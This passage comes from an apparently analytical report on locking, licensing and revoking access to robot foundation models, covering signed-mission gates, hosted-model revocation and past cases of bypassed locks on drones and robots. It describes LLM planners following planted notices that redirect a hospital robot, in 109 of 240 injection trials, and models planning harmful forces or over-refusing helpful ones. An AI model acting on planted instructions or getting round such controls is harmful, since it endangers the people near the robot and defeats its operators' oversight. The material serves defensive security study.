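Here o_t is the current image, v is a small vision encoder on the robot, h_(t−k) is the cloud's output for an image taken k steps earlier, and g is the action head that produces the action â_t. In training, the team ran the backbone on a current image and a randomly delayed one, and required the same correct action from each. An old image is less useful for predicting exact movements, so the cloud part tends to learn what the task is, while the part on the robot handles the details.

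In simulation, with random delays of up to 40 steps, the split model succeeded in 64% to 78% of attempts, depending on the set of tasks. VLASH, an earlier method for coping with delay, succeeded in at most 6.4%. On a real Franka arm with one second of added network delay, the split model succeeded in 8 of 10 static trials and 7 of 10 dynamic ones, while VLASH failed every time. Ten trials are too few for a precise success rate, but the difference is large.

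This tolerance for delay makes it harder for a provider to disable the robot by cutting off the server. The robot never waits for the server and always uses the last features it received, so if the provider stopped answering, the arm could keep working from an old description of its task. The main tests delayed the features but didn't cut them off, so they don't show how long the arm would remain useful. The maker could program the arm to stop after a second or two without fresh features, but that timer would be a licence check running on the robot, and someone with access to the device might remove it.

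When the whole model runs on the server, the arm can keep moving for at most a second after the connection drops. This helps enforcement, but the routine that brings the blade to rest has to work without the server.

### Refusing and withdrawing access

If a kitchen arm requests two action chunks a second, the provider has 57,600 chances to refuse in an eight-hour day. The server can check the account each time, and if the provider closes the account, the arm stops when its current chunk ends. This method revokes access faster than any other lock in this field because the owner has no earlier copy of the model to go back to. The provider can also read the instruction and look at the images before answering.

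A limited search found no published description of how robot-model providers screen requests or how often they close accounts, so it is hard to say how well this works in practice. One weakness is that an account doesn't identify which robot arm is being controlled. In the situation that Liu and colleagues consider for their watermark, a business partner wraps a hosted robot model in its own software, forwards requests to the model and resells the result. A licensed kitchen could do the same for an unlicensed one, and the provider would see only more requests from the licensed customer. The provider could ask each robot for remote attestation, but would then depend again on hardware that the customer owns.

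The owner also depends on the provider to stay in business, and some robots have stopped working when a company closed its service. Customers who know this may prefer a model they can run themselves, even an older one.

### Copying a model from its movements

A remote server keeps a model's weights secret, but it has to send out the model's actions, which an attacker could use to copy the model. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), which covers model stealing in general, defines it as an attempt to clone a model, at least in part, by approximating its behaviour or obtaining details such as its structure or weights. Researchers have tried it on many kinds of model, including some for autonomous driving. A limited search found no study that set out to copy a robot foundation model through its service.

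The nearest evidence comes from the watermark tests. The hidden mark that Liu and colleagues designed didn't carry over to student models, but a less hidden one, which gave the robot's movements a repeatable pattern, did. Detection scores for that mark were between 0.74 and 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A provider who wants to recognise copies therefore has to accept a mark that is easier for others to find and offers fewer distinct keys. These experiments tested the marks, so they provide little evidence about how many requests a useful copy would take.

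Amir and colleagues argue that copying a model is likely to be expensive. Companies train foundation models on large and varied private datasets, often from many robots, and an attacker with a handful of robots would see only a small part of the model's behaviour. Providers can limit the rate of requests or charge for them. A copy also usually performs worse than the original.

This is a good argument about copying the whole model, but someone who only wants the arm to cut needs to copy only that skill. They could train an open model such as π0.5 on recordings of a licensed arm at work. As with OML's cap on authorised answers, a rate limit strict enough to prevent this would also keep the kitchen from using its arm. Copying may not save the attacker much work, though, because a person can demonstrate cutting by hand without leaving records on anyone's server.

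### A signed mission

A command gate can work without keeping the model secret. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, describe one for robots whose plans come from a language model. They are concerned with actions that are physically safe but unauthorised. In their example, a hospital robot has to take medicine to Nurse Station 101, but its camera picks up a notice saying that the station is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The planner changes the destination, and an ordinary safety monitor detects no problem because the new route is clear.

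AuthGuard-R begins with a mission, a structured record of what the robot may do. A program drafts the mission from the operator's request, and the operator confirms it. The operator's private key then signs it:

σ = Sign(H(tag ‖ M))

Here M is the mission in a fixed format, H is a hash function that reduces it to a short fingerprint, and the tag prevents anyone from reusing the signature in a different system. Changing any field in M invalidates the signature.

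The planner can propose anything, but software first converts each proposal into a standard form that lists the type of action, the object, the places and the numerical settings. The gate then computes

Auth(M, a, s, t) = C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ C_m

for action a in state s at time t. Each C is a yes-or-no check, and the symbol ∧ means "and", so one failure is enough to block the action. For the kitchen arm, the checks might look like this:

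| What the gate checks | What the mission might allow |
|---|---|
| Robot | This arm only |
| Time | Until 14:30 today |
| Object | Onions and the small knife |
| Place | The board beside the sink |
| Parameters | Blade speed and force below set limits |
| State | The guard is closed |
| Source of the instruction | The signed mission, not text seen by the camera |

The gate also looks the mission up in a registry, which shows whether it is active, finished or revoked. This stops anyone from reusing an old mission, provided nobody can restore the registry to an earlier state. Riskier actions can require two or more signatures. A separate safety gate then checks for physical hazards, and the robot moves only if both gates allow it. Each log entry records a decision and a hash of the previous entry, so later changes are detectable if someone stores the latest hash elsewhere.

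Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker who gets an unauthorised action past the gate must have forged a signature or found two missions with the same fingerprint, both thought to be infeasible. The proof assumes that the gate applies the rules correctly and that the robot's information about its own state is accurate. If the arm's software mistakes a hand for an onion, the signatures can all be valid and the gate will let the action through.

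### Testing the gate without a robot

The prototype is about 1,800 lines of Python. In the first test, Chepuri and Srivastava wrote 11 unauthorised actions that were physically safe by design, along with seven legitimate ones. A safety gate alone let all 18 through. With AuthGuard-R added, the system blocked the 11 unauthorised actions and allowed the seven legitimate ones.

They then tested whether real planners would propose such actions. They gave missions to two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, and added misleading text that appeared to come from a camera, a microphone or a printed note. In some trials the text followed fixed templates, and in others a second model rewrote it after each response.

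| Planner | Fixed text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 60 followed | 12 of 60 followed |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 of 60 followed | 36 of 60 followed |

The planners followed the false instruction in 109 of 240 trials, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. The planners differed greatly in how often they followed it, which is a good reason to put the check outside the model. The gate's perfect score was largely to be expected, because the gate compares a proposed field with a signed one and the test changed exactly those fields. The seven legitimate actions are too few to show that the gate rarely blocks such actions. A gate that wrongly blocked a third of legitimate actions would still have about a 6% chance of allowing all seven.

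During development, one mission was supposed to let the robot return to base only when its battery was low, but nobody had written that condition into it. The gate allowed the return because the signed mission allowed it. After the team added the condition, the gate blocked the same action. A kitchen robot would have the same problem if its mission permitted a knife without specifying where the knife may go.

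These tests used no robot or simulator. The paper gives a formula for the delay but no measured times. Its gate is also designed for planners that name their steps, such as "pick up the onion", whereas a VLA like π0 produces joint angles. In a robot that combines the two, the gate could approve the instruction to slice an onion but couldn't check that the VLA followed it. A second gate nearer the motors could enforce limits on speed, force and position, but it couldn't determine from those measurements what the arm was cutting.

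The attacker in this work controls the planner and everything it reads, but can't alter the gate, steal the signing key or send commands directly to the motors. The proof doesn't cover dishonest operators. AuthGuard-R would therefore help protect a licensed kitchen against a planted notice, but wouldn't stop the kitchen's operator from using the robot to harm someone. The maker could instead hold the signing key and approve each mission, but an owner who wanted to escape that control would then have a reason to remove the gate.

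### Checking approval again before each command

A mission that was acceptable when the operator signed it may not be acceptable when the arm moves. The forum post *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?*, by RLSOK's developer, points out that a version of a robot's software can also stay installed and running after someone has withdrawn its approval. RLSOK, an open-source project, is meant to check just before each command whether the software version, the robot and its controller still match what was approved, and to withhold the command if they don't. Its permits are short-lived, so an approval lapses unless someone renews it.

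The evidence comes from the developer and is very limited. In the example, the software recorded an approved controller for five simulated joints and returned "would allow". When the developer switched to a different controller for the same joints, the software returned "would block". RLSOK sent no commands. The developer says that the result isn't a claim about physical safety and that the record of the controller isn't authenticated. After looking at the website and the software, one forum member replied that they had "no idea what this actually does". The idea still seems sound, because revoking a permission has no effect unless something checks for the revocation.

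Conditions can also change in the middle of an action. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, built a control layer that checks actions beforehand and monitors them as they run. In 1,000 simulated trials it stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during execution, a robot without this layer always continued unsafely, while a robot with it did so 22.2% of the time. Methods that only checked beforehand blocked unauthorised actions just as well but detected none of the later changes. For the kitchen arm, half a second is long enough for a hand to reach the board after the gate has approved a chunk. The miss rate of nearly 4% also shows that gates make mistakes when the task is more complicated than comparing two fields.

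### The same weights can move an arm differently

A gate might identify an approved model by the fingerprint of its weight file. Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, shows why this isn't enough. Many robot models output numbers on a standard scale, and separate settings convert them into physical movements. For each dimension i of the action, the conversion is

a_i = low_i + z_i · (high_i − low_i)

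where z_i is the model's output and low_i and high_i describe the range of movement in the training data. Suppose the model outputs 0.5. With a range from −10 to 10, the result is 0, meaning no movement. With a range from 0 to 30, it is 15. The weights and the output are the same in both cases, but only one of the arms moves.

Tai replayed recorded demonstrations in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, after swapping in settings from a closely related dataset. Success fell from 28 out of 28 to 2 out of 28 in one group of tasks, and from 26 out of 26 to none in another. Shifting gradually from the original settings to the new ones in the first group gave 28, 17, 7, 0 and 2 successes, so even a partial change caused many failures. Developers often copy such settings from one project to another, so it is easy to make this swap by accident.

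The replay used fixed sequences of actions, so the robot couldn't detect and correct errors. A model that monitors its progress might do somewhat better. Tai doesn't claim that the results certify the safety of real robots, and the tests measured failed tasks, not injuries. But wider ranges make the same output produce a larger movement, so a wrong setting could push a blade further or faster than anyone had tested.

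The maker should therefore sign the weights together with the conversion settings, the image processing, the gripper convention and the control rate. Tai's formula can compare two sets of settings before the robot moves and without running the model. A gate that limits speed or position should also come after the conversion, where it receives real movements.

The settings would make a poor key, even if they were kept secret. Six dimensions need only 12 numbers, and someone with a few recordings of the arm could probably estimate them well enough.

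### Commands that bypass the gate

The provider's server could sign each chunk of actions, along with the arm's identity and an expiry time, and the gate could block anything else. Checking a modern signature takes well under a millisecond on an ordinary processor, so two checks a second would use almost none of its processing time.

This works only if every command passes through the gate. Many robots run on ROS 2, open robot software in which separate programs exchange messages. Its security features are off by default, and without them any program on the network may be able to send a movement command. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest protecting the messages with SROS2, which gives each program an identity and a list of permissions. In 2022, Deng and colleagues reported flaws in SROS2 that could let an intruder on the robot's network get around those permissions. A command could then reach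 the motors without passing through the gate, however good the signature scheme.

If the gate crashes or its clock is wrong, even without an attack, AuthGuard-R blocks ordinary actions but still allows a small set of emergency actions approved in advance, such as stopping or releasing a dangerous force. The maker has to choose these carefully because they don't need a fresh signature. For example, letting go is sensible when the arm is gripping someone's wrist, but it could injure them if the arm is holding a knife above them.

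### Can a gate recognise a dangerous use?

AuthGuard-R mostly avoids this question by listing what the robot may do. That suits a kitchen where the robot has only a few tasks. But people buy general-purpose robots for jobs that nobody has listed, and a broad permission such as "assist the patient" still requires the system to distinguish help from harm.

Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, looked at how hard that can be. They asked three vision-language models to plan the force and twist a robot should apply in a scene with a person. The helpful tasks were setting a dislocated wrist, making a surgical cut in the stomach and massaging a neck. The harmful ones were breaking the wrist, stabbing the man and strangling the neck. Each pair involves the same part of the body and often similar movements.

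The team phrased the request in five ways, each with and without a safeguard. The safeguard combined Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, with an instruction to stop if the plan might break that law. Ten attempts at each combination produced 1,800 responses. The team counted a response if it proposed a force above 5 on a unitless scale.

| Type of plan | Requests | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
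|---|---|---|---|
| Force and twist | Harmful | 53% | 19% |
| Force and twist | Helpful | 50% | About 38% |
| Grip strength | Harmful | 67% | 1.7% |
| Grip strength | Helpful | 91% | 45% |

The grip results come from a smaller test with 360 responses, in which any force above zero counted. The safeguard reduced harmful plans more than helpful ones in both tests, but the loss of helpful plans was large and varied by model. With the safeguard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of helpful grips fell from 73% to zero, while GPT 4.1 Mini still gave them every time.

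Xie and colleagues tested models from early 2025 with a deliberately simple safeguard, and a newer model with better instructions could well separate harmful requests from helpful ones more cleanly. No robot carried out the plans, so some of the "helpful" forces might have hurt the patient. Most of the harmful requests also stated their purpose openly, whereas a person who wanted to injure someone could hide that purpose by asking for "a firm massage".

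A gate that receives only forces and positions has less information than these models did. In the force-and-twist test, a limit of 5 would have blocked every plan the team counted, including the helpful ones. To allow massage but prevent strangling, the gate would need information about how the person is responding and what the user intends. A cryptographic key can't prove either, but it can show that a licensed physiotherapist approved the session, which shifts the decision to someone who can be held responsible. This probably helps most when few people hold such a licence and the holders have something to lose.

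### Moving the weights to another arm

A command gate restricts an arm but not the model that controls it. If the restaurant has a copy of the weights and its arm accepts only signed cutting commands, the restaurant can connect the same weights to an arm with no gate, which will not check for signatures. AuthGuard-R ties each mission to one robot. This stops the mission from working on a second robot that has its own gate, but it doesn't restrict the use of the weights.

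The move takes some work because a different arm may have different joints, cameras and limits, and Tai's results show that even a small mismatch in the settings can ruin a task. The restaurant might have to fine-tune the model on new recordings. Fine-tuning is a normal part of using open models, and the developers publish instructions for it. Buying an identical arm and replacing its controller could be easier.

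A gate could have a wider effect if most robot arms on the market had one that was hard to remove. Anyone trying to avoid the gate would then need an older arm, or one built from hobby motors, which might be too weak or imprecise for some dangerous jobs. Manufacturers would have to agree to fit gates, or a law would have to require them, and honest developers would need a way to get signatures. Small robot arms can still be dangerous, since even a light one can hold a knife, but they would be difficult to cover because anyone can buy motors and assemble one at home.

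## What happened to locks on robots and drones already sold

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, spent about ten years selling drones that were designed not to enter certain airspace. Makers of robot dogs, humanoids, cars and toys have also sold machines with locks. None of these locks guarded a robot foundation model, but they all had to work on machines that other people owned, a condition that few of the laboratory studies tested.

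### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI's system compared a drone's GPS position with a map of restricted areas. The app warned pilots near a restricted area, and the drone would not enter it (Fortune, 2015). DJI (2025) dates the first version to 2013, when there were few formal drone rules, and describes it as a voluntary feature. The system was meant to stop people from accidentally flying into the airspace around places such as airports, prisons and government buildings.

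This geofence was a kind of command gate. Restricting flight by location is easier than restricting cutting, because a drone can measure its location, but a robot arm cannot sense its user's intent.

Pilots with a good reason could get an exception. In the milder "authorisation zones", they confirmed their identity with a credit card or a text message, according to Drone Nerds' *How to Unlock a GEO Zone*. For restricted zones, they had to send documents, such as a waiver from the aviation authority, and DJI reviewed each request by hand, according to DroneDeploy's *NFZ DJI Unlock Procedures*.

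If DJI approved the request, it issued an unlocking licence. The pilot's app logged in to their account, downloaded the licence and loaded it onto the aircraft, according to DJI's developer documentation. DJI tied each group of unlocked zones to one aircraft's serial number. A licence for an authorisation zone lasted three days by default if the pilot applied in advance, and a custom licence could last up to a year.

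DJI checked who was asking, for which machine and for how long, and in restricted zones it also relied on a public authority's judgement of the flight. Few of the proposals for robots are this specific, and no authority currently approves individual uses of a kitchen arm. The credit card check was much weaker, because a card is no evidence of what its owner plans to do, but it did leave a record.

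Drone operators needed DJI's unlock even when a government had already given them permission to fly. Propeller Aero, a drone-surveying company, tells customers in *Unlocking Airspace Through DJI Fly Safe* that they need both DJI's unlock and approval from the relevant authority. A surveyor with official clearance to work beside an airport might still have to wait for DJI.

### Modified drones

In July 2017, VICE's technology site Motherboard reported that hobbyists were modifying DJI drones to remove their flight restrictions, and that the company was trying to stop them with software updates. A Russian company, Coptersafe, sold ready-made modifications, so customers didn't need the skill to find a weakness themselves. There is no reliable count of how many drones people modified, or how many of those they flew somewhere dangerous.

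Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues later found 16 flaws in DJI drones and described them in *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* (2023). According to Ruhr University Bochum, where several of them worked, an attacker could override the airspace limits and change a drone's serial number. DJI fixed the flaws before the team published.

### Why DJI replaced the block with a warning

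In January 2024, DJI began replacing the block with a warning in the UK and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the United States and the remaining EU countries in January 2025. In the formerly restricted zones, the app now shows an alert, and the pilot decides whether to continue.

DJI argued that aviation authorities now publish official maps and enforce their own rules, and that the operator should bear final responsibility. It also pointed to Remote ID, a system in which drones broadcast their identity and position by radio. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, said Remote ID gave authorities "the tools needed to enforce existing rules", according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. DJI did not give modified drones as a reason for the change.

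DJI was therefore moving from prevention to identification. That may be enough for careless pilots and anyone who fears a fine. It does less to stop someone who accepts the risk of arrest or can falsify the drone's identity. The Bochum team examined DJI's older DroneID, not Remote ID, but its finding about serial numbers suggests that identification, like a block, can fail because the owner controls the machine.

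The block could also fail when nobody was trying to defeat it. On 9 January 2025, four days before the American change, a DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles, where a temporary flight restriction was in force. Lawyers for the drone's pilot said that he had relied on the geofence and that it had not worked. They had an interest in saying so, but their account points to a real risk that people will check the rules less carefully if they expect the machine to stop them.

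### What a Spot licence unlocks

Boston Dynamics began selling Spot, a four-legged robot, to businesses online in 2020 for just under $75,000, according to CBS News' *Dog-Like Robot 'Spot' From Boston Dynamics Now On Sale For $75,000* (2020). The standard robot can walk and climb stairs, but at least two groups of functions require what the company calls a special-permissions licence.

One of these is dancing, and Boston Dynamics' *Spot Choreography SDK* covers the tools for writing routines and running them on the robot. The other is direct control of the joints, which Boston Dynamics' *Joint Control API (Beta)* describes. A program can set the position, speed and force of each joint, and the company recommends sending 100 to 333 commands a second for complex behaviour such as running a trained machine-learning policy. Researchers can buy the licence for joint control as part of Boston Dynamics'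 *RL Researcher Kit*.

The joint-control licence is probably the closest thing on the market to a key for learned robot policies. It unlocks an interface that any network can use, so a network could make a licensed robot walk faster or kick. Every command must include an end time, after which the robot stops executing it. This protects against a program that crashes, but not against one written to cause harm.

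There seems to be no public account of anyone bypassing these licences. That is weak evidence of their strength, because few people own a Spot and a researcher who wants joint control can buy a licence for it. The licences also don't closely match the risk of misuse, since Spot needs special permission to dance but not to carry an object strapped to its back towards someone.

### The paintball gun

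Under the December 2025 version of Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), a buyer who uses Spot as a weapon, or to harm or intimidate people or animals, immediately loses the software licence. The company may then disable some or all of the robot's functions.

Boston Dynamics has more power over a robot that it still owns. Its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) let it cancel the lease with ten days' notice or repossess the robot if it has credible information that a customer intends to break an important term. Customers also can't sublet a leased Spot or pass it on without permission. A similar rule would prohibit passing on the second-hand kitchen arm without permission, though it might not prevent it.

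In February 2021, the art collective MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on a Spot it had bought and let strangers drive the robot around a gallery over the internet. Boston Dynamics knew about the plan and objected. According to MSCHF, the company offered the group two free robots if it removed the gun (CBS News, *Boston Dynamics Condemns 'Spot's Rampage' Event*). A member of the group told Digital Trends that the company seemed to have some way of shutting the robot down (*They strapped a paintball gun onto a Spot robot*).

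Michael Perry, a vice president at Boston Dynamics, told Digital Trends that the company had no switch to disable a Spot instantly. He said it could revoke the licence for a robot's serial number, which would cut the robot off from periodic software updates, and the robot "won't be active anymore". He had told the Associated Press in 2020, in an interview carried by NDTV, that a robot would eventually deactivate if the company did not renew its licence.

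VICE's *Boston Dynamics* instead reads the company's public statement as a sign that it had no control over a robot after selling it. Perry's description is more specific and probably more accurate, but the difference mattered little in practice, because the event was due to last a few hours and a revocation that took effect at a later update would come too late. The operator of a hosted model, by contrast, could refuse to generate the next half second of movement.

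Perry also said it was "unclear" whether the event broke the terms. Buyers had to agree not to arm the robot or intentionally use it as a weapon, which seems to cover a mounted gun, but this gun fired paintballs in an art gallery. Even with an instant switch, someone at the company would have had to decide whether this use broke the terms. MSCHF didn't have to break any lock, because it only needed a robot that could walk and carry a load. The event ended when Spot malfunctioned, according to The Conversation's *Is Spot a good dog*, but there is no confirmed evidence that Boston Dynamics caused the failure.

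### Refusing the sale

Boston Dynamics has had clearer success restricting how its robots are used by turning down sales. Perry said the company had refused a lucrative order from a haunted house that wanted Spot to frighten visitors. In 2026, it withdrew from a sale to a firm that supplies police departments, according to Semafor's *Worker backlash over flash bang grenades sank Boston Dynamics robot deal*. The plan was to fit the robots with devices such as flash-bang grenades.

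Boston Dynamics' ethics committee had at first approved that sale. A spokesperson said the terms barred using the robots for protest control and limited them to situations with armed or barricaded suspects or hostages. Employees objected, partly because they doubted that the company could control what police did with the robots afterwards. The company then backed out, saying that the deal risked undermining its pledge against weaponisation.

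Refusing a sale is easy and needs no cryptography, but it only works if buyers are honest about their plans. A seller would probably approve a buyer who doesn't mention weapons.

### One key for every Unitree robot

Unitree, a Chinese company that makes robot dogs and humanoids, encrypted the Bluetooth messages that owners use to set up a robot's Wi-Fi, but every robot had the same key in its software. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) showed in *Cybersecurity AI* that an attacker could use this key and a second flaw to take full control of a G1 humanoid.

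Makris published the keys in July 2025. The flaws were still present on 20 September, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), and a compromised robot could attack others within Bluetooth range without human help. NIST's *CVE-2025-60250* (2025), the US government's record of the flaw, classifies it as a hard-coded cryptographic key.

The key was for AES, a standard cipher whose keys have at least 128 bits, so it could not feasibly be guessed. But skilled work on one robot was enough to find it, and once published, the key worked on the whole fleet. If the maker of the kitchen arm gave every licensed kitchen the same unlocking key, one careless or curious customer could unlock cutting for everyone.

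Unitree also put a stronger lock on the G1 by encrypting some of its internal files in two layers. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that researchers recovered the fixed key to one layer. After more than 500 attempts, they still could not fully decrypt the other, which depends on the individual robot's hardware. They rated the robot's overall security B+.

That result supports binding keys to hardware, with two reservations. The reported attempts were mathematical, so they provide little evidence of whether the keys would survive an owner's attack on the chip itself. The stronger layer also didn't prevent someone from taking over the robot through Bluetooth, because an attacker can make the robot move without decrypting its files.

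Unitree's Bluetooth key was meant to protect owners from strangers, so its failure mainly exposed the owners. The failure also matters for licensing, because a hijacked robot may already have a valid licence, and the hijacker could then use the licensed skills without breaking the lock on them.

### Channels back to the maker

An older Unitree robot dog, the Go1, had a remote-access channel that its buyers hadn't been told about. Without logging in, anyone who found its public web interface could see the robots' locations and watch live video from those online, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). If the owner hadn't changed the default password, an intruder could also drive the robot.

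Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1 sent data about its sensors and software to remote servers every five minutes without notifying the operator. A maker needs a connection like this to revoke a licence, but owners who discover one they never agreed to have good reason to block it.

Unitree said on 29 September 2025 that it had completed most of the fixes, according to Ammon News' *Unitree humanoid robots send data to China every 5 minutes*. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* reports that another researcher has since found new flaws in the G1 that could also spread from robot to robot, although he tested them on only two machines.

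Other makers may do better, but outsiders often can't tell. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of six major platforms, describes wide differences between them. For one platform, it found no published independent audit, no disclosed flaws and no public details of how the maker manages its keys. The lack of disclosed flaws could mean that the locks are good or that nobody has looked for flaws.

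### Inside Tesla's driver-assistance computer

Tesla's Autopilot is closer to a robot policy than DJI's geofence or Spot's licences are. It uses neural networks to process camera images and help steer, and it runs on a sealed computer in a car that the customer owns. Tesla sells some of Autopilot's abilities as paid upgrades. It protects the computer's software and models with keys, including one unique to each computer that identifies it to Tesla's servers.

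In December 2023, Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob of the Technical University of Berlin presented a physical attack on this computer at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. The attack gave them full control of the system and let them extract its code, stored user data and unique key. The German magazine Der Spiegel reported that their tools cost about €600. Earlier that year, they and a fourth researcher had broken into Tesla's separate entertainment computer, which let them unlock paid features such as heated rear seats. They said Tesla couldn't fix that weakness with a software update.

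The €600 excludes the researchers' time and years of training, so it doesn't mean that an ordinary car owner could do the same. But the attack does show that secure processors can be broken in a car on the road as well as in a laboratory. The restaurant with the second-hand arm would need to hire someone with similar skills, or wait for such a person to publish a method.

Someone who unlocks a Tesla's heated seats has to repeat the work on the next car, which limits Tesla's losses, but someone who extracts the car's software or a robot model's weights has to do it only once. Giving every machine its own key, as Tesla did, prevents the fleet-wide failure that Unitree had, but it doesn't prevent people from copying software or weights that have been extracted.

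The researchers pointed out that the protection that hides Tesla's models from competitors also makes it harder for outsiders with no interest in piracy to get camera recordings and sensor data after a crash. An inspector investigating an injury caused by the kitchen arm could have the same trouble.

### A companion robot that lost its server

Moxie was a small robot companion for children that sold for about $800. It used language models on remote servers to hold conversations. In December 2024 its maker, the Californian start-up Embodied, announced that a funding round had failed and that it was closing. The company warned that Moxie could not perform its core functions without the servers, and some parents had to explain to a child that the robot would soon stop talking. Most owners could not expect a refund.

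Embodied hadn't designed Moxie's dependence on its servers as a lock, but shutting them down effectively revoked every customer's access at once. As it closed, the company released an update that let owners connect the robot to a replacement server on their own computer, using free software called OpenMoxie. This helped families with someone able to set up a server.

For a conversational toy, this was a considerate thing to do. The decision would be much harder for a company whose server kept a dangerous skill from unlicensed users. If the company closed without releasing anything, honest kitchen owners would be left with useless arms. If it released the weights, the restriction would end for everybody. The company could arrange in advance for another organisation to take over the server and its keys, but customers would have to pay for that, and the successor could fail too.

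### Who got past the locks, and who paid for them

| Lock | Who held the key | Who got past it | Reported skill or cost | Whom it inconvenienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI's geofence | DJI | Hobbyists, a commercial seller and university researchers | Expertise at first, later a purchase | Pilots who already had official permission |
| Spot's licence | Boston Dynamics | MSCHF didn't need to | A $75,000 robot and a paintball gun | No owner, as far as reports show |
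| Unitree's Bluetooth key | Every robot had the same one | Security researchers | Skilled work once, then a published key | Owners, whom it left exposed |
| Tesla's computer | Tesla, with a unique key in each unit | Three university researchers | About €600 of tools, plus expertise | Owners and investigators who want crash data |
| Moxie's server | Embodied | Embodied opened it | Setting up a server at home | Families who had paid for the robot |

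The attackers in these cases found a copy of the key, attacked the machine around it or used functions that the lock didn't cover. None defeated a cipher by trying every key. This fits the theoretical argument that an attacker takes the easiest route, but the five cases were chosen because something happened, so they can't show how often each route succeeds.

The table may also make locks look worse than they are. Security researchers publish the locks they break, but a pilot who gives up because a drone won't take off is unlikely to make the news, so the number of misuses these locks deterred is unknown. DJI's geofence could have prevented thousands of careless flights near airports while failing against nearly everyone who set out to defeat it, and the public record would look much the same.

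DJI removed the block in some European countries a year before others, so researchers have a rare chance to estimate its effect by comparing reports of drones near airports in the two groups. Nobody seems to have published this comparison. The reports are unreliable because witnesses sometimes mistake other objects for drones and seldom know the model. The countries were also changing their own rules at the time, which could obscure the block's effect. DJI may also know how often the block stopped its drones from flying and how many unlocking requests the company rejected. Those figures would be useful even if they didn't show what each pilot intended.

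These results would apply only partly to robot foundation models. A person who wanted to get round the geofence had to modify the drone or buy one from another maker, whereas someone who extracts a robot model's weights can run them on a different machine without the lock. Most of the people who broke these locks wanted to fly freely, study a product or make a point, and many told the maker what they had found. Someone who unlocked a robot arm to hurt people would have no reason to tell the maker.
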